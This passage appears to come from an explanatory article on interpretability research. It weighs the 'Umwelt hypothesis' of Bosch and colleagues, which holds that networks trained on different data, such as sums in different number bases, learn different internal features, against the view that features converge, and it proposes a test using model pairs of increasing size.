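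Broad data are a more serious challenge, because a training set with both kinds of sums would make both kinds of features useful. Bosch and colleagues consider a model large enough to combine every Umwelt. They predict that it would need a way to select what is relevant at the moment, so only parts of it would resemble any individual system. They call this question theoretical, and no experiment has tested the prediction. Researchers could still transfer findings between two such models if both contained the same parts.

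The Umwelt hypothesis has its own weakness. Its list of possible constraints is open-ended, so someone can find a constraint to explain any difference after the fact. The paper also counts differences between networks with different random initial weights as systematic, but features can't be adapted to a random seed. Neither hypothesis predicts, for example, which frequencies a network uses for addition modulo 113.

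The number experiments fit the Umwelt account better, since changing the base or the tokeniser changed the features in ways researchers can explain. The agreement among today's large language models doesn't favour either account, because these models learn from overlapping web text with similar architectures and objectives. A better test would be to train pairs of models on different data, such as sums in base 10 and base 15, and gradually increase their size. If Bosch and colleagues are right, the two models' features should remain different as the models grow.
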